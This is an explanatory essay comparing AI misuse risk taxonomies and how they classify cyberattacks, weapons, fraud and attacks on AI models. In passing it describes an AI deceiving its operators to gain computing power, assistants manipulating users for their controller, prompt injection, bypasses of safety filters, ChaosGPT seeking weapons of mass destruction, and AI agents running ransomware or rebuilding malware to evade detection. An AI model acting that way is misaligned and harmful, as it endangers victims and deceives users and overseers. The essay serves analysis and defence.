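# Risk taxonomies for AI misuse and the place of cyber weapons in them

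## Misuse, dual use and what a risk taxonomy does

A risk taxonomy is a set of categories for sorting risks by a stated principle. Researchers, companies and governments have built dozens for artificial intelligence (AI), and a typical one has a category for misuse, the intentional use of an AI system to cause harm. That category usually includes cyberattacks, along with chemical and biological weapons, autonomous weapons, fraud, surveillance and propaganda. These taxonomies affect which kinds of misuse AI developers test their models for, and developers tie safeguards to the results. Legislators have also begun to write similar categories into law.

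Misuse is hard to classify because a legitimate request and a malicious one can be identical. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer might type this to fix the flaws before anyone exploits them. An intruder who has obtained someone else's code could type the same words, and the model would return the same list. The difference lies in what the person plans to do next, which the company running the model cannot see. OpenAI trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as those for credential theft. For ambiguous requests it checks who the user is, a practice known as trusted access, which in effect classifies the person instead of the request.

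So the categories name intentions and outcomes, while whoever has to apply them often has only a request to go on.

### Hazard, harm, risk, and who meant it

Safety engineers distinguish between hazard, harm and risk. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Harm is damage, such as an injury, a theft or the loss of a hospital's records. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies the methods of safety engineering to advanced AI, defines hazard and risk this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, defines both in nearly the same words.

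A model that can find flaws in software is a hazard under these definitions. The risk it poses to hospitals, for example, depends on how many people would use it to attack them, how well hospitals defend themselves, and how bad the damage would be. Listing a hazard does not establish any of these. Bengio and colleagues therefore warn that including a risk in their survey does not imply that it is likely or severe.

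They then sort risks by how the harm comes about, into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Take the hospital again:

- An extortionist uses an AI system to break into its network. That is misuse.
- A security firm tells an AI agent to test some other network, and the agent strays into the hospital's and knocks it offline. Nobody wanted this, and it counts as a malfunction, or accident.
- Hundreds of hospitals buy software that the same model wrote, with the same flaw in every copy. No single purchase was malicious or even careless, and yet the whole sector is now fragile. This is a structural harm, which Bengio and colleagues call systemic. (The word is a trap. In the European Union's AI Act, "systemic risk" means a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, which is a different idea.)

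The differences between the three matter to the people who have to prevent them, though the patients may not notice any. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for auditors, separates intentional attacks from unintentional failures because threat modelling and quality assurance are different disciplines. That seems right, because an adversary, unlike a software bug, looks for gaps in a defence and adapts when they are closed.

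Some writers use "misuse" only for intentional harm, while others use it more broadly. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) defines a misuse case to include accidental as well as malicious misuse. It also quotes a draft of the EU AI Act in which "reasonably foreseeable misuse" means any foreseeable use outside the system's intended purpose. That would include a nurse asking a shopping chatbot about a dosage. Two documents can therefore both use the word "misuse" but cover quite different people. For weapons, the intentional sense is the useful one because weapons are almost always built deliberately.

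Even when the terms are defined, it can be unclear whether a person or an AI system caused a harm. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and tried to record which of the two causes each risk. For 21% of the risks they coded, the cause was ambiguous or was an interaction between the two.

### Two meanings of "dual use"

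People who say that misuse is hard to define often add that AI is "dual-use". The term has two histories and means something different in each.

The older sense of "dual-use" is the one used in export control. A machine tool or an encryption product is dual-use if it has both civilian and military applications, and governments require licences before a company may ship it to certain buyers. Some forty states coordinate such controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement. The concern is use by other states' armies rather than military use in general, since the exporting state's own army may well be a customer.

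In the life sciences, "dual use" means that research has both beneficial and harmful uses. The standard reference is the 2004 Fink report, written by a US National Academies committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink. The committee was concerned that honest research on pathogens can also teach someone how to spread disease on purpose. It listed seven classes of experiment that deserved review before they went ahead, including work that would show how to make a vaccine ineffective. The US government then created an advisory board, which in 2007 proposed a narrower label, "dual-use research of concern", for research whose results others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. Without the words "of concern", a rule using the label would have covered nearly all of biology, because nearly any biological research could somehow help someone do harm.

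Either of the two senses can apply without the other. A program that schedules supply trucks for an army has a military use without anybody misusing it, while a program that makes fake intimate images of real people does harm but has almost no military use.

AI writers mostly use "dual use" in the second sense, though they tend to mention both. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) starts from civilian and military uses, then widens the term to "beneficial and harmful ends" and bases its argument on the wider definition. It describes AI as "dual-use in the same sense that human intelligence is" because the field aims to automate tasks that take intelligence, and only some of those tasks are benign. A drone that can deliver a parcel needs few changes to deliver explosives, and software that examines programs for flaws can be used for both attack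 and defence.

This makes a general-purpose model dual-use almost by definition, since programming, chemistry, persuasion and many other skills have harmful applications. The label therefore doesn't distinguish one such model from another, and AI needs, as biology did, a way to identify which dual uses are of concern. Brundage and colleagues leave open whether the question of dual use applies to the whole field, a single algorithm, the hardware, the software or the data. AI resembles cryptography in that both are immaterial, run on ordinary computers, have many legitimate uses, and can protect as well as harm, so governments might by default try to control AI through export rules, as they once tried to control cryptography. Brundage and colleagues count that history among the examples of poor regulation.

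Two further terms help narrow the scope. CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) refers to weapons or threats of those four kinds, which share a potential for mass harm. Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other tools available to them. A model that repeats dangerous information found in any library gives its user little uplift. Researchers measure uplift by having some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt it with, say, only an internet connection. The result depends on the person, because a novice may gain a great deal from a model that doesn't help an expert.

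### How a taxonomy sorts, and how to tell a good one

Suppose a criminal gang uses a language model to write malware that locks a hospital's records. The gang demands a ransom, and a patient dies during the resulting delay. Where in a risk taxonomy does this case belong?

Where a taxonomy places a criminal gang's fatal ransomware attack on a hospital depends on what it sorts by. Sorting by actor groups the attack with organised crime, and puts an intelligence service that runs identical code in a different category. Sorting by intent makes it extortion, along with blackmail using faked photographs. Sorting by means groups it with other malware, including malware used for espionage that hurt no one. Sorting by domain makes it a matter of digital security, or possibly of health. Sorting by severity groups it with other fatal attacks, while the same malware in a bakery's accounts would rank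 with petty theft.

Whether to sort risks by actor, means or severity depends on who is using the list. A detective cares about the actor, an engineer who builds a filter for dangerous requests cares about the means, and an emergency planner cares about severity. A list causes trouble when it mixes these principles, placing "terrorism" (an actor and a motive) beside "malware" (a means) and "mass casualties" (a severity). Slattery and colleagues avoid this by classifying risks under two separate systems. The first records which entity causes a risk, whether it does so on purpose, and whether this happens before or after the AI system goes into use. The second records which of seven domains the effects fall in. They could place 86% of their 1,725 risks in the first system and 87% in the second; the rest were too vague or were not risks at all.

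The two classic tests of a taxonomy are whether its categories together cover everything in their field and whether each case falls into only one of them.

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) builds a taxonomy of AI harms from Reddit comments. The researchers checked by hand how fully it covered each entry in the domain system of Slattery and colleagues. It fully covered fraud and scams, but only partly covered the entry that joins cyberattacks to weapons and mass harm. For that entry, they found matches for AI-written malware and for tricks that defeat a model's safeguards, but none for weapons. A taxonomy omits risks that are missing from its source material, and Reddit users probably post about scams that affected their relatives but have no experience of nerve agents to post about.

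Passing the second test usually requires a tie-breaking rule. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which classifies attacks on AI agents, assigns each elementary attack to exactly one of eight classes according to its "decisive causal mechanism", and records the target, objective and impact separately. If an attacker plants a hidden trigger in a model and the trigger later makes the model misuse a software tool, the case counts as a planted trigger. The rule works, but somebody has to judge which mechanism was decisive, and an incident that combines several attacks must first be separated into its elementary attacks.

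Most AI taxonomies are not designed to be both exhaustive and mutually exclusive. Slattery and colleagues found that many have overlapping categories for the sake of completeness, while others leave out risks to stay short. Bengio and colleagues say that their three categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive.

How much overlaps and gaps between categories matter depends on what the taxonomy is used for. Some taxonomies only describe. If a catalogue lists an attack on a hospital under both cybercrime and threats to health, a reader may count it twice, but little else follows. Other taxonomies trigger action. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. In these documents, a developer commits to particular safeguards once its models reach stated levels of ability. If a framework requires a restricted release for one category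 and only monitoring for another, a company can choose which rule to follow when a case fits both. If a dangerous ability fits no category, no rule covers it. Developers and lawmakers have often borrowed their categories from surveys, and categories that were good enough for a survey can fail badly when they determine which safeguards apply.

### The 2018 starting point

Later writers most often start from the survey by Brundage and colleagues. It grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017 and appeared a year later, with 26 authors from universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and companies, including OpenAI. Others had already written about single dangers, such as the subversion of autonomous weapons, but Brundage and colleagues believed nobody had yet analysed AI and malicious intent as a whole.

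*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* defines malicious use loosely, as all practices "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society". It excludes accidents. It also excludes structural harms, such as mass unemployment or a race among developers to cut corners on safety, though it describes these as real and urgent. It divides malicious uses into three domains, according to the kind of security an attack damages.

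Digital security concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems. Threats to it include automated hacking and deceptive messages that software tailors to each victim. Physical security concerns physical attacks on people or infrastructure, and the main examples involve drones and other robots. Political security concerns a society's ability to hold truthful and free public discussion and to make legitimate policy on that basis. Mass surveillance and faked video threaten this ability. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the domains overlap. Someone who hacks a car and crashes it attacks both a computer system and a person, and may do so for a political reason.

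Brundage and colleagues expected AI to change the threats in all three domains in the same few ways. Familiar attacks would become easy enough for more people to carry out against more targets, and some new ones would become possible, such as convincing imitation of a particular person's voice. The character of attacks would also change. In 2018 a fraudster had to choose between sending one crude message to a million people and a well-researched message to one, and automation was expected to make well-researched messages possible on a large scale. This was a forecast, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented AI-based cyberattack at the time. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues could cite developers' own reports that groups linked to states were using AI models in their operations.

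This scheme puts cyberattacks in their own domain, separate from explosives and armed drones. Chemical and biological weapons have no domain, and come up mainly as precedents for governing dual-use technology. Unlike later lists, the scheme has no class resembling "cyber and CBRN weapons".

The same work by Brundage and colleagues covers any actor who "deploys AI technology or compromises an AI system" to undermine somebody's security. Later writers have named these two cases separately. Malicious use, in the strict sense, means using an AI system to carry out an attack, while malicious abuse means attacking the AI system itself, for example by corrupting the data from which a model learns or by stealing the model.

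Criminologists make much the same distinction. Maras's *AI crime* (2026) adopts an older division of cybercrime into crimes against the machine, crimes using the machine and crimes in the machine. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) separates crimes that use AI as a tool from crimes against AI.

Taxonomies don't draw the line between malicious use and malicious abuse consistently. *Artificial Intelligence Crime* (Blauth, Gstrein and Zwitter, 2022) lists four types of each. The types of malicious use are social engineering (tricking people into giving up secrets or money), misinformation, hacking and autonomous weapons. The types of malicious abuse include attacks on a model's integrity, which fit the category, and "unintended AI outcomes", which are hard to call malicious. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) drops the distinction and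 puts attacks on models, faked video and disinformation together under "Misuse".

The distinction is still worth keeping because the defences differ. A developer defends against abuse by securing its own systems, and against use by restricting what customers can do, which annoys customers when it makes mistakes. But the terms describe steps in an attack better than whole attacks. A thief who steals a model, strips out its safeguards and then has it write malware has committed abuse first and use afterwards. Use can also come first, as when an intruder uses one AI system to corrupt another that guards a company's network, and then enters the network.

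## How Gabriel et al. (2024) classify malicious uses

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) covers both malicious use and malicious abuse in Chapter 8, "Malicious Uses". The twenty-chapter report, written mostly by people at Google DeepMind and Google Research, is about AI assistants, which it defines as artificial agents that take instructions in ordinary language, then plan and carry out a series of actions for their users. For example, an assistant might book laboratory time for a scientist and email possible collaborators. Chapter 8 is about people who would use the same abilities against others.

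The chapter takes its definitions of both terms from Brundage and colleagues, and adds that malicious use need not break any law. (Chapter 7 of the same report counts unintentional misuse as misuse too, so the word has two meanings within one volume.)

### Four classes, or three

The chapter's headings give four classes:

| Class | Subclasses |
|---|---|
| Offensive cyber operations | Spear-phishing at scale; discovery of software vulnerabilities; malicious code generation |
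| Adversarial AI | Getting round a model's safeguards; prompt injection; theft of data and models |
| Harmful content at scale | Non-consensual content; fraudulent services |
| Authoritarian surveillance, censorship and use | Surveillance and targeting of citizens; delegation of decisions to malicious actors |

Researchers who followed Brundage call adversarial AI "abuse". In a prompt injection, for instance, an attacker plants instructions in text that an assistant will read, such as a web page or an email, and the assistant follows them. Non-consensual content includes fake nude images of real people, and fraudulent services are deceptive websites and apps.

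Gabriel et al. (2024) give three versions of their taxonomy, so anyone who cites it has to choose one. The chapter's synopsis lists three dimensions and leaves out surveillance, while its conclusion lists four. The report's last chapter treats cyber operations and harmful content as malicious purposes, and adversarial attacks as a separate risk. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2026), a short summary of the report, keeps that separation. I think the discrepancy matters because the classes do not all sort threats in the same way.

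The four classes of malicious use in Gabriel et al. (2024) rest on different criteria. The first class depends on what an attack does to a computer system, the second on the target being an AI model, the third on what the model produces, and the fourth on who is behind it. A stalker who uses an assistant to track one person does much the same thing as a secret police force, but the stalker's use falls under non-consensual content, where Gabriel and colleagues mention automated targeting of individuals for harassment.

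They call their list "a representative set of domains" and say that it is not exhaustive.

### What assistants add to older threats

Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries can already attack networks, steal data and interfere in elections without AI. They claim that AI can change misuse risks "in kind and in degree", but they do not say which of their examples are which. Cheaper and more convincing phishing is plainly a change of degree, but the line between the two is not sharp. Prompt injection looks like a new kind of threat because it requires a machine that follows instructions in whatever text it processes, yet they compare it to an old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form.

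The argument that assistants in particular widen misuse rests on four features:

- Tool use lets an assistant act on websites and run code that it has written, where a plain chatbot could only describe what to do.
- Multimodality is the ability to take in or produce images, sound and video as well as text.
- Deeper reasoning and planning lets an assistant work through tasks with many steps. In 2024 the main technique was to have a model write out intermediate steps before it answered.
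- Memory, whether through longer inputs or a separate store of past interactions, lets an assistant adapt to its user, and also gathers private information in one place.

The argument that tool use adds risk is the strongest, because an assistant with tools can act without a person to carry out its advice. The argument for multimodality is thin, since Gabriel and colleagues say little more than that it makes assistants more powerful and may affect privacy and security. An assistant with memory may change its behaviour over time, so a test before release may not reflect how it behaves a year later. The features also work together, which makes it hard to say how much risk each one adds.

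In 2024 the most capable public assistants were still mainly text-only chatbots, and Gabriel and colleagues thought that this limited the damage when someone got round the safeguards. That assessment is out of date. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse of its Claude models that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic picked its most notable cases, so this proportion does not apply to ordinary misuse. According to The News International's *Researchers uncover first fully autonomous AI ransomware attack* (2026), the security firm Sysdig also documented an operation in which an AI agent scouted the target, stole credentials, moved through the network and destroyed data without human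 direction.

### The cyber class

Chapter 8 defines an offensive cyber operation as a malicious attack on a computer system or network that aims to gain unauthorised access to it, or to manipulate, deny, disrupt, degrade or destroy it. The attack may go through the network, the hardware or the software. The word "malicious" distinguishes these attacks from the work of penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems and who take many of the same steps as an intruder.

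Phishing means posing as someone trustworthy to get information out of people or make them do something. Spear-phishing targets a particular person or organisation. An assistant can imitate how a company's staff usually write to one another, and it can add urgency or fear to make people act before they think. Brundage and colleagues had forecast this mass production of well-researched messages.

However, phishing does not quite fit the definition of its class. A fraudster who uses a forged email to persuade a bookkeeper to pay a false invoice has attacked the bookkeeper, but has not gained access to a computer system or damaged one.

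The second subclass is the discovery of vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker in. The most valuable are zero-days, which the software's maker does not know about. Gabriel and colleagues wrote that only well-funded states and technically sophisticated groups used zero-days, because finding them by hand usually took substantial resources and ingenuity. Citing a 2021 paper, they also wrote that AI tools for penetration testing were limited to easy and medium-difficulty operations. They expected both limits to loosen.

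Both constraints have loosened. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who had a working zero-day exploit and planned to use it on many victims at once. The exploit bypassed the second step of a two-step login in a popular administration tool, though the attacker still needed a valid password. Google has high confidence that an AI model helped find and exploit the flaw, partly because the script was full of textbook-style explanations and included an invented severity score. Google told the software's maker and may have stopped the attack before it began. These were established criminals, so the case does not show that a beginner could do the same. Anthropic provides better evidence about less skilled attackers. It found a politically motivated hacker and various individual criminals each running campaigns against several victims, which it estimates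 would have required many skilled operators a year earlier.

The third subclass is malicious code generation. Gabriel and colleagues focus mainly on code that keeps changing. Older antivirus programs recognise malware by its signature, a pattern known from earlier infections, but a program that rewrites itself each time it runs has no stable pattern to match. Researchers had built proofs of concept in which a harmless-looking file queried an AI assistant each time it ran and received new malicious code.

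Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that by November 2025 attackers had begun to use AI-enabled malware in active operations, including tools that alter their behaviour while running. In 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group still called many attempts at AI-assisted disguise experimental. Anthropic, though, describes a Russian espionage group whose agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rebuilt the malware until they no longer did. Chapter 8 mentions this idea in a single sentence, as something AI-generated code could make possible.

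Each of these abilities also has a defensive use, and Gabriel and colleagues call assistants a double-edged sword. Defenders can use an assistant to extract warnings from large collections of threat data, or to review system logs after a break-in and generate the questions an analyst would ask. An assistant can also point out common mistakes in programmers' code and help with fuzzing, which means feeding a program large amounts of odd input to see what makes it fail. Penetration testing has both defensive and offensive uses, since a tool that guides a hired tester will guide an attacker equally well. The chapter gives no estimate of whether attackers or defenders gain more.

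### A phishing campaign that ends in ransomware

Suppose a gang uses an AI assistant to extort a freight company. The assistant works out from public sources who pays the invoices and how the finance director writes. It builds a copy of the company's login page and drafts forty emails in the director's style, each with a link to the copy. When one employee types in a password, the gang enters the network and runs malware the assistant wrote, which encrypts the shipping records and displays a ransom note on every screen.

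The emails are cyber operations because they are spear-phishing. They also fit Gabriel and colleagues' description of harmful content at scale, since they are deceptive, personalised text that costs almost nothing to produce, and fraud is one of the examples given. The false login page is a fraudulent service, a subclass of harmful content, because it exists to harvest credentials. Entering the network is a cyber operation by definition. The encrypting program should come under malicious code generation, but the chapter mentions ransomware by name only under fraudulent services, as one of the things a deceptive app might install.

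The ransom note is harder to classify. The closest match in the chapter is a remark about blackmail, under non-consensual content. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) describes a real data-extortion scheme in which Claude wrote the ransom notes and studied the victims' stolen financial data to decide how much to demand. Working out a price from somebody's accounts is neither an attack on a computer nor harmful content, at least outside the context of extortion.

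If the whole campaign needs one label, "offensive cyber operation" fits best, because the company's main loss is the use of its systems and the other steps lead up to that. But the label can be applied only afterwards. Another gang could send the same forty emails, ask for a payment instead of a password, and commit fraud without ever touching the network. When someone asks the assistant to draft the emails, neither it nor its developer can tell which of the two crimes is under way.

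Real cases can also fit more than one category. One French-speaking operator in Anthropic's report ran both a system for harvesting credentials and an online shop for stolen payment cards. Anthropic has separate areas for cyber operations and for scams and fraud, and it put this operator under cyber operations.

One way to reduce the overlap is to classify the steps of an attack. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), from Google DeepMind, follows an attack through its typical stages, using security firms' existing models of the attack chain. The freight company incident then becomes one case with several stages, and an evaluator can ask at which of them AI made a difference. This works for attacks on computer systems but is less useful for analysing the gang that only wanted the payment.

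### Delegation to a malicious controller

The last subclass in chapter 8 is the only one in which the user is the victim rather than the attacker. People who let an assistant make decisions for them also hand those decisions to whoever really controls the assistant, and a malicious controller can nudge them in a bad direction.

The owner of an assistant that helps millions of people choose loans, news and doctors could have it slightly favour whatever suits the owner, without any break-in or suspicious user request. Gabriel et al. (2024) say that such influence falls short of what one might call an "attack". It might be legal, need not violate any terms of service, and may be hard for people to recognise. They add that if a few assistants came to guide many others, one controller could influence a very large number of people.

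Using an assistant to manipulate its users counts as malicious use under the definition in Gabriel et al. (2024), which requires intent and harm but no crime. It fits awkwardly in its category because whoever controls the assistant need not be an authoritarian government. Chapter 5, on value alignment, also lists an assistant that manipulates users to serve its developer's goals, but as a form of misalignment. The same assistant can be both misaligned and maliciously used.

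This subclass also has the weakest defences. Most of the safeguards in chapter 8 are for developers to implement, and they depend on the developer being on the user's side. Gabriel and colleagues offer no remedy specific to delegation and leave that to future work.

### What they recommend

The first of three groups of recommendations covers developers' own practices. Gabriel and colleagues want developers to review possible harms before release and to use red teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weak points. They think red teams should simulate whole attacks by different kinds of attacker, against the developer's infrastructure as well as the model, instead of testing one forbidden request at a time. After release, developers should monitor how people use the assistant and be able to disable its actions quickly. Many risks come from the other software that people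 connect to an assistant, which tests before release will miss.

Gabriel and colleagues also say developers should share worrying results with one another and with regulators. They point to the US government's vulnerabilities equities process as a possible model, which they say encourages companies to report flaws by removing their liability. That is a poor description of the process, which US agencies use to decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep the flaw for their own operations. Protecting companies that report problems may still be a good idea.

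The second group concerns research. Work on misuse was scattered across fields such as cybersecurity and adversarial machine learning, and Gabriel and colleagues call for collaboration, shared data sets and common testing methods. The third is for governments, which should acquire technical expertise, help build up independent red teams, encourage companies to report incidents, and rehearse with developers what each would do in a crisis.

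None of this advice depends on the four classes. A red team testing for spear-phishing would work quite differently from one testing for mass surveillance, but the advice is the same for both. The taxonomy in chapter 8 is only descriptive, so the overlaps between its classes cause few problems there.

### No class for weapons

Chapter 8 has no class for lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack human targets without further human intervention, or for chemical or biological weapons. A paragraph about evading safeguards mentions "weapons acquisition" in passing, in a short list of extreme risks taken from Shevlane and colleagues.

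The omission is less complete in the report as a whole than in the chapter. Chapter 7, on safety, cites experiments in which requests about making illicit drugs and chemical weapons got past a language model's filters. It also describes ChaosGPT, an AI agent that searched Google for weapons of mass destruction after an anonymous user told it, perhaps as a joke, to destroy humanity. When chapter 7 introduces ChemCrow, an assistant for chemists, it refers the reader to chapter 8, which has nothing on chemical hazards. However, no chapter is about weapons, and none of the twenty risks that the MIT AI Risk Repository draws from the report concerns them.

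The scope of chapter 8 may explain why it omits autonomous and chemical weapons. Gabriel and colleagues limit the chapter mainly to assistants that were available at the time, at least as research demonstrations, or likely to arrive soon. This explains the absence of autonomous weapons well, since a drone that picks its own targets is not an assistant that converses with its user. It explains the absence of chemical weapons less well, because the experiments in chapter 7 were research demonstrations of this kind.

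Anthropic sorts the misuse it found into seven areas. Five of them fit somewhere in chapter 8: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, and distillation, which is copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The chapter has no place for biological misuse or conventional weapons development, but Bengio and colleagues give biological and chemical risks their own section.

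Because Gabriel et al. leave weapons out, chapter 8 groups cyberattacks with fraud, fake images and tampering with AI models, as a problem of crime and computer security. But the repository of Slattery and colleagues codes the chapter's cyber class under "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", a coding that the website PromptRiskDB reproduces.

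## How risk catalogues group cyberattacks with other weapons

The AI Risk Repository of Slattery and colleagues is a public database compiled entirely from other people's lists of risks and run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland. It groups cyberattacks with weapons, and this grouping has spread because auditors and survey researchers have adopted the repository's classes or mapped their own onto them.

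### How Slattery and colleagues built the repository

In April 2024 Slattery and colleagues searched an index of academic research and seven preprint servers for documents that mentioned AI, a word such as "risk" or "harm", and a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy". They also followed citations and asked experts, for a total of 17,288 records. They screened 7,945 of these, using software that learned from their choices and moved promising records up the queue. They already knew of four important papers, and the software's first model ranked one of them several thousand places down, so they switched to a second model, which surfaced it almost immediately. Forty-three documents qualified, and experts' later recommendations added 31.

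The repository's rules excluded documents about a single kind of risk, such as specialist taxonomies of cyberattacks or biological threats. Its material on weapons therefore comes mostly from generalists, who tend to cover the subject briefly.

Three of the researchers then coded the risks, one coder per risk, and followed each source's wording instead of guessing what its authors meant. They could code each risk under both of the repository's systems.

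The causal taxonomy classifies each risk by entity (human or AI), intent and timing (before or after deployment). Slattery and colleagues adapted it from a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and gave each category an "other" option for unclear or mixed cases. A risk counts as intentional if the harm is an expected result of pursuing a goal, whether the goal is a human's or an AI's. For example, an AI system that deceives its operators to get more computing power counts as acting intentionally. Across the database, sources attribute 42% of risks to AI systems and 38% to humans. The most common combination, at 18%, is a human acting intentionally after deployment, which roughly matches this reference's definition of misuse.

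The other system, the domain taxonomy, has seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system failures and limitations. These domains contain 24 numbered subdomains. The three under malicious actors and misuse are disinformation and surveillance (4.1), cyberattacks and weapons (4.2), and fraud and manipulation (4.3).

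### How cyberattacks came to share a class with weapons

Subdomain 4.2, "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", covers using AI to "develop cyber weapons (e.g., by coding cheaper, more effective malware)", to develop or improve other weapons, and to cause mass harm with weapons. The examples of other weapons are lethal autonomous weapons, CBRN weapons and high-yield explosives. The name combines a means of attack, an activity and a degree of severity, so malware that disables one dental office's scheduling system falls in the same category as a nerve agent.

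Slattery and colleagues adapted their domains from a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind. That taxonomy had an entry for "Assisting code generation for cyber security threats" but none for weapons. Slattery and colleagues coded a first sample of 100 risks against it, then added or widened entries for those that didn't fit. After this round, the cyber entry also covered weapon development and mass harm. Weapons were apparently added there because they were malicious and didn't fit any other entry.

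Autonomous weapons first had a separate entry, among the failures of AI systems. The next version omits it, and the notes on that revision explain other changes but not this one. The description of category 4.2 offers a reason, however. In it, Slattery and colleagues accept that autonomous weapons can malfunction, but attribute the risk in most cases to deliberate decisions by the people who control them.

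Of the documents with codable risks, 60% have at least one in subdomain 4.2, one of the most widely covered. But the subdomain holds only 5% of all risks, or about two per document that covers it. Two entries are too few to treat malware, pathogens and armed drones separately, so some of the grouping probably comes from the repository's sources.

The repository puts the cyber class of Gabriel et al. (2024) in 4.2. PromptRiskDB's *Offensive Cyber Operations (General)* lists the other codes for the entry on cyber operations in general as human, intentional and post-deployment. About half of that entry's passage describes how assistants help defenders, which a code for harm cannot record. Gabriel et al. also count phishing as a cyber operation, but the repository places it at least partly in 4.1, disinformation and surveillance, where Slattery and colleagues cite them on phishing in the category's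 description.

### One exploit in three classes

Suppose a model writes a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, for a popular file-sharing program. Depending on the rest of the story, the risk belongs in 4.2, in the subdomain for dangerous capabilities (7.2) or in the one for attacks on AI systems (2.2). Sources describe the risks in these subdomains quite differently:

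| Subdomain | Share of all risks | Share of documents | Caused by humans | Intentional | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks (2.2) | 7% | 34% | 78% | 75% | 58% |
| Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm (4.2) | 5% | 60% | 76% | 85% | 89% |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities (7.2) | 5% | 26% | 7% | 70% | 45% |

The repository does not assign duties, but each placement suggests who has to do something.

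If a thief asks the model for the exploit and uses it to copy a law firm's files, the case belongs in 4.2. A person caused the harm, so the response falls to whoever can stop that person or block the attack. The company that runs the model can close the thief's account, the police can investigate, and the maker of the file-sharing program can fix the flaw.

If the exploit turns up in a developer's test before release, and nobody has attacked anyone, the case falls under 7.2, which covers abilities that could cause mass harm through a malicious person, an AI system with its own goals, or a malfunction. With no attacker to ban, the developer has to decide whether to release the model, and with what restrictions.

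The exploit belongs in 2.2 if the file-sharing program runs on an AI company's own servers and the thief uses the exploit to steal a model. The AI company must then secure its systems. The exploit would go in the same class whether an AI or a person wrote it.

One exploit could fit all of these descriptions. Slattery and colleagues say their domains overlap, but their coders had to choose the single most relevant subdomain for each risk. A security manager who looks only under attacks on AI systems will miss the exploit if the coder put it in subdomain 4.2.

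The classification also depends on one coder's judgement. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that coding every risk twice would have reduced error, and that they have not formally tested whether independent users would classify new risks in the same way. They did check agreement on which documents to include, which is an easier question than how to classify an exploit, and two reviewers agreed on 21 of 23 trial records.

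The repository does not record how likely or severe a risk is, or how risks interact. This is a particular problem for subdomain 4.2, which has "mass harm" in its name, because users cannot separate the entries in which mass harm is plausible from those about minor attacks, such as one on a dentist's appointment system. The number of entries cannot substitute for ratings of likelihood or severity, since it measures how often people write about a risk.

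### Catalogues that draw other lines

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates cyberattacks from other weapons, which 4.2 groups together. Its Generative AI Profile, published in July 2024, lists twelve risks, including "CBRN Information or Capabilities" and "Information Security". Information security covers both hacking with AI's help and attacks on AI systems, such as the theft of a model. This suits an ordinary company, whose security staff will deal with both and probably have no expertise in chemical weapons. The repository misses the part about attacks on AI systems, because Slattery and colleagues coded NIST's profile to 4.2 but not to 2.2.

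The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, groups cyberattacks with biological and chemical weapons under malicious use but gives each its own section. The same category has sections on criminal uses of AI-generated content and on manipulation. Malicious intent defines the category, and the evidence for each risk can be assessed separately.

Some catalogues sort risks by origin, so they don't need a weapons class. IBM's AI Risk Atlas, for example, groups risks under training data, inference, output, agents and non-technical causes (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026, *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*). Malware and instructions for a poison could both count as harmful output. Slattery and colleagues found risks from IBM's atlas in 16 of their 24 subdomains, but none in subdomain 4.2, which covers cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm.

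A more radical alternative is to describe each risk along several dimensions instead of giving it one place in a list. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses seven:

- Intent: whether anyone means to cause the harm.
- Competency: whether the harm comes from what the AI does well or from its failures.
- Entity: whether humans or AI systems cause it.
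- Polarity: whether it involves one agent or several interacting ones.
- Linearity: whether the causes lead straight to the harm or work through feedback loops.
- Reach: whether the harm stays with those directly involved or spills over to outsiders.
- Order: whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of some earlier effect.

Chin attaches safeguards to the possible values. For intentional risks, these include checking customers' identities, disrupting malicious use and strengthening cybersecurity. Safeguards for one risk can therefore apply to a new risk that shares a value with it, even if a conventional list would place the two far apart.

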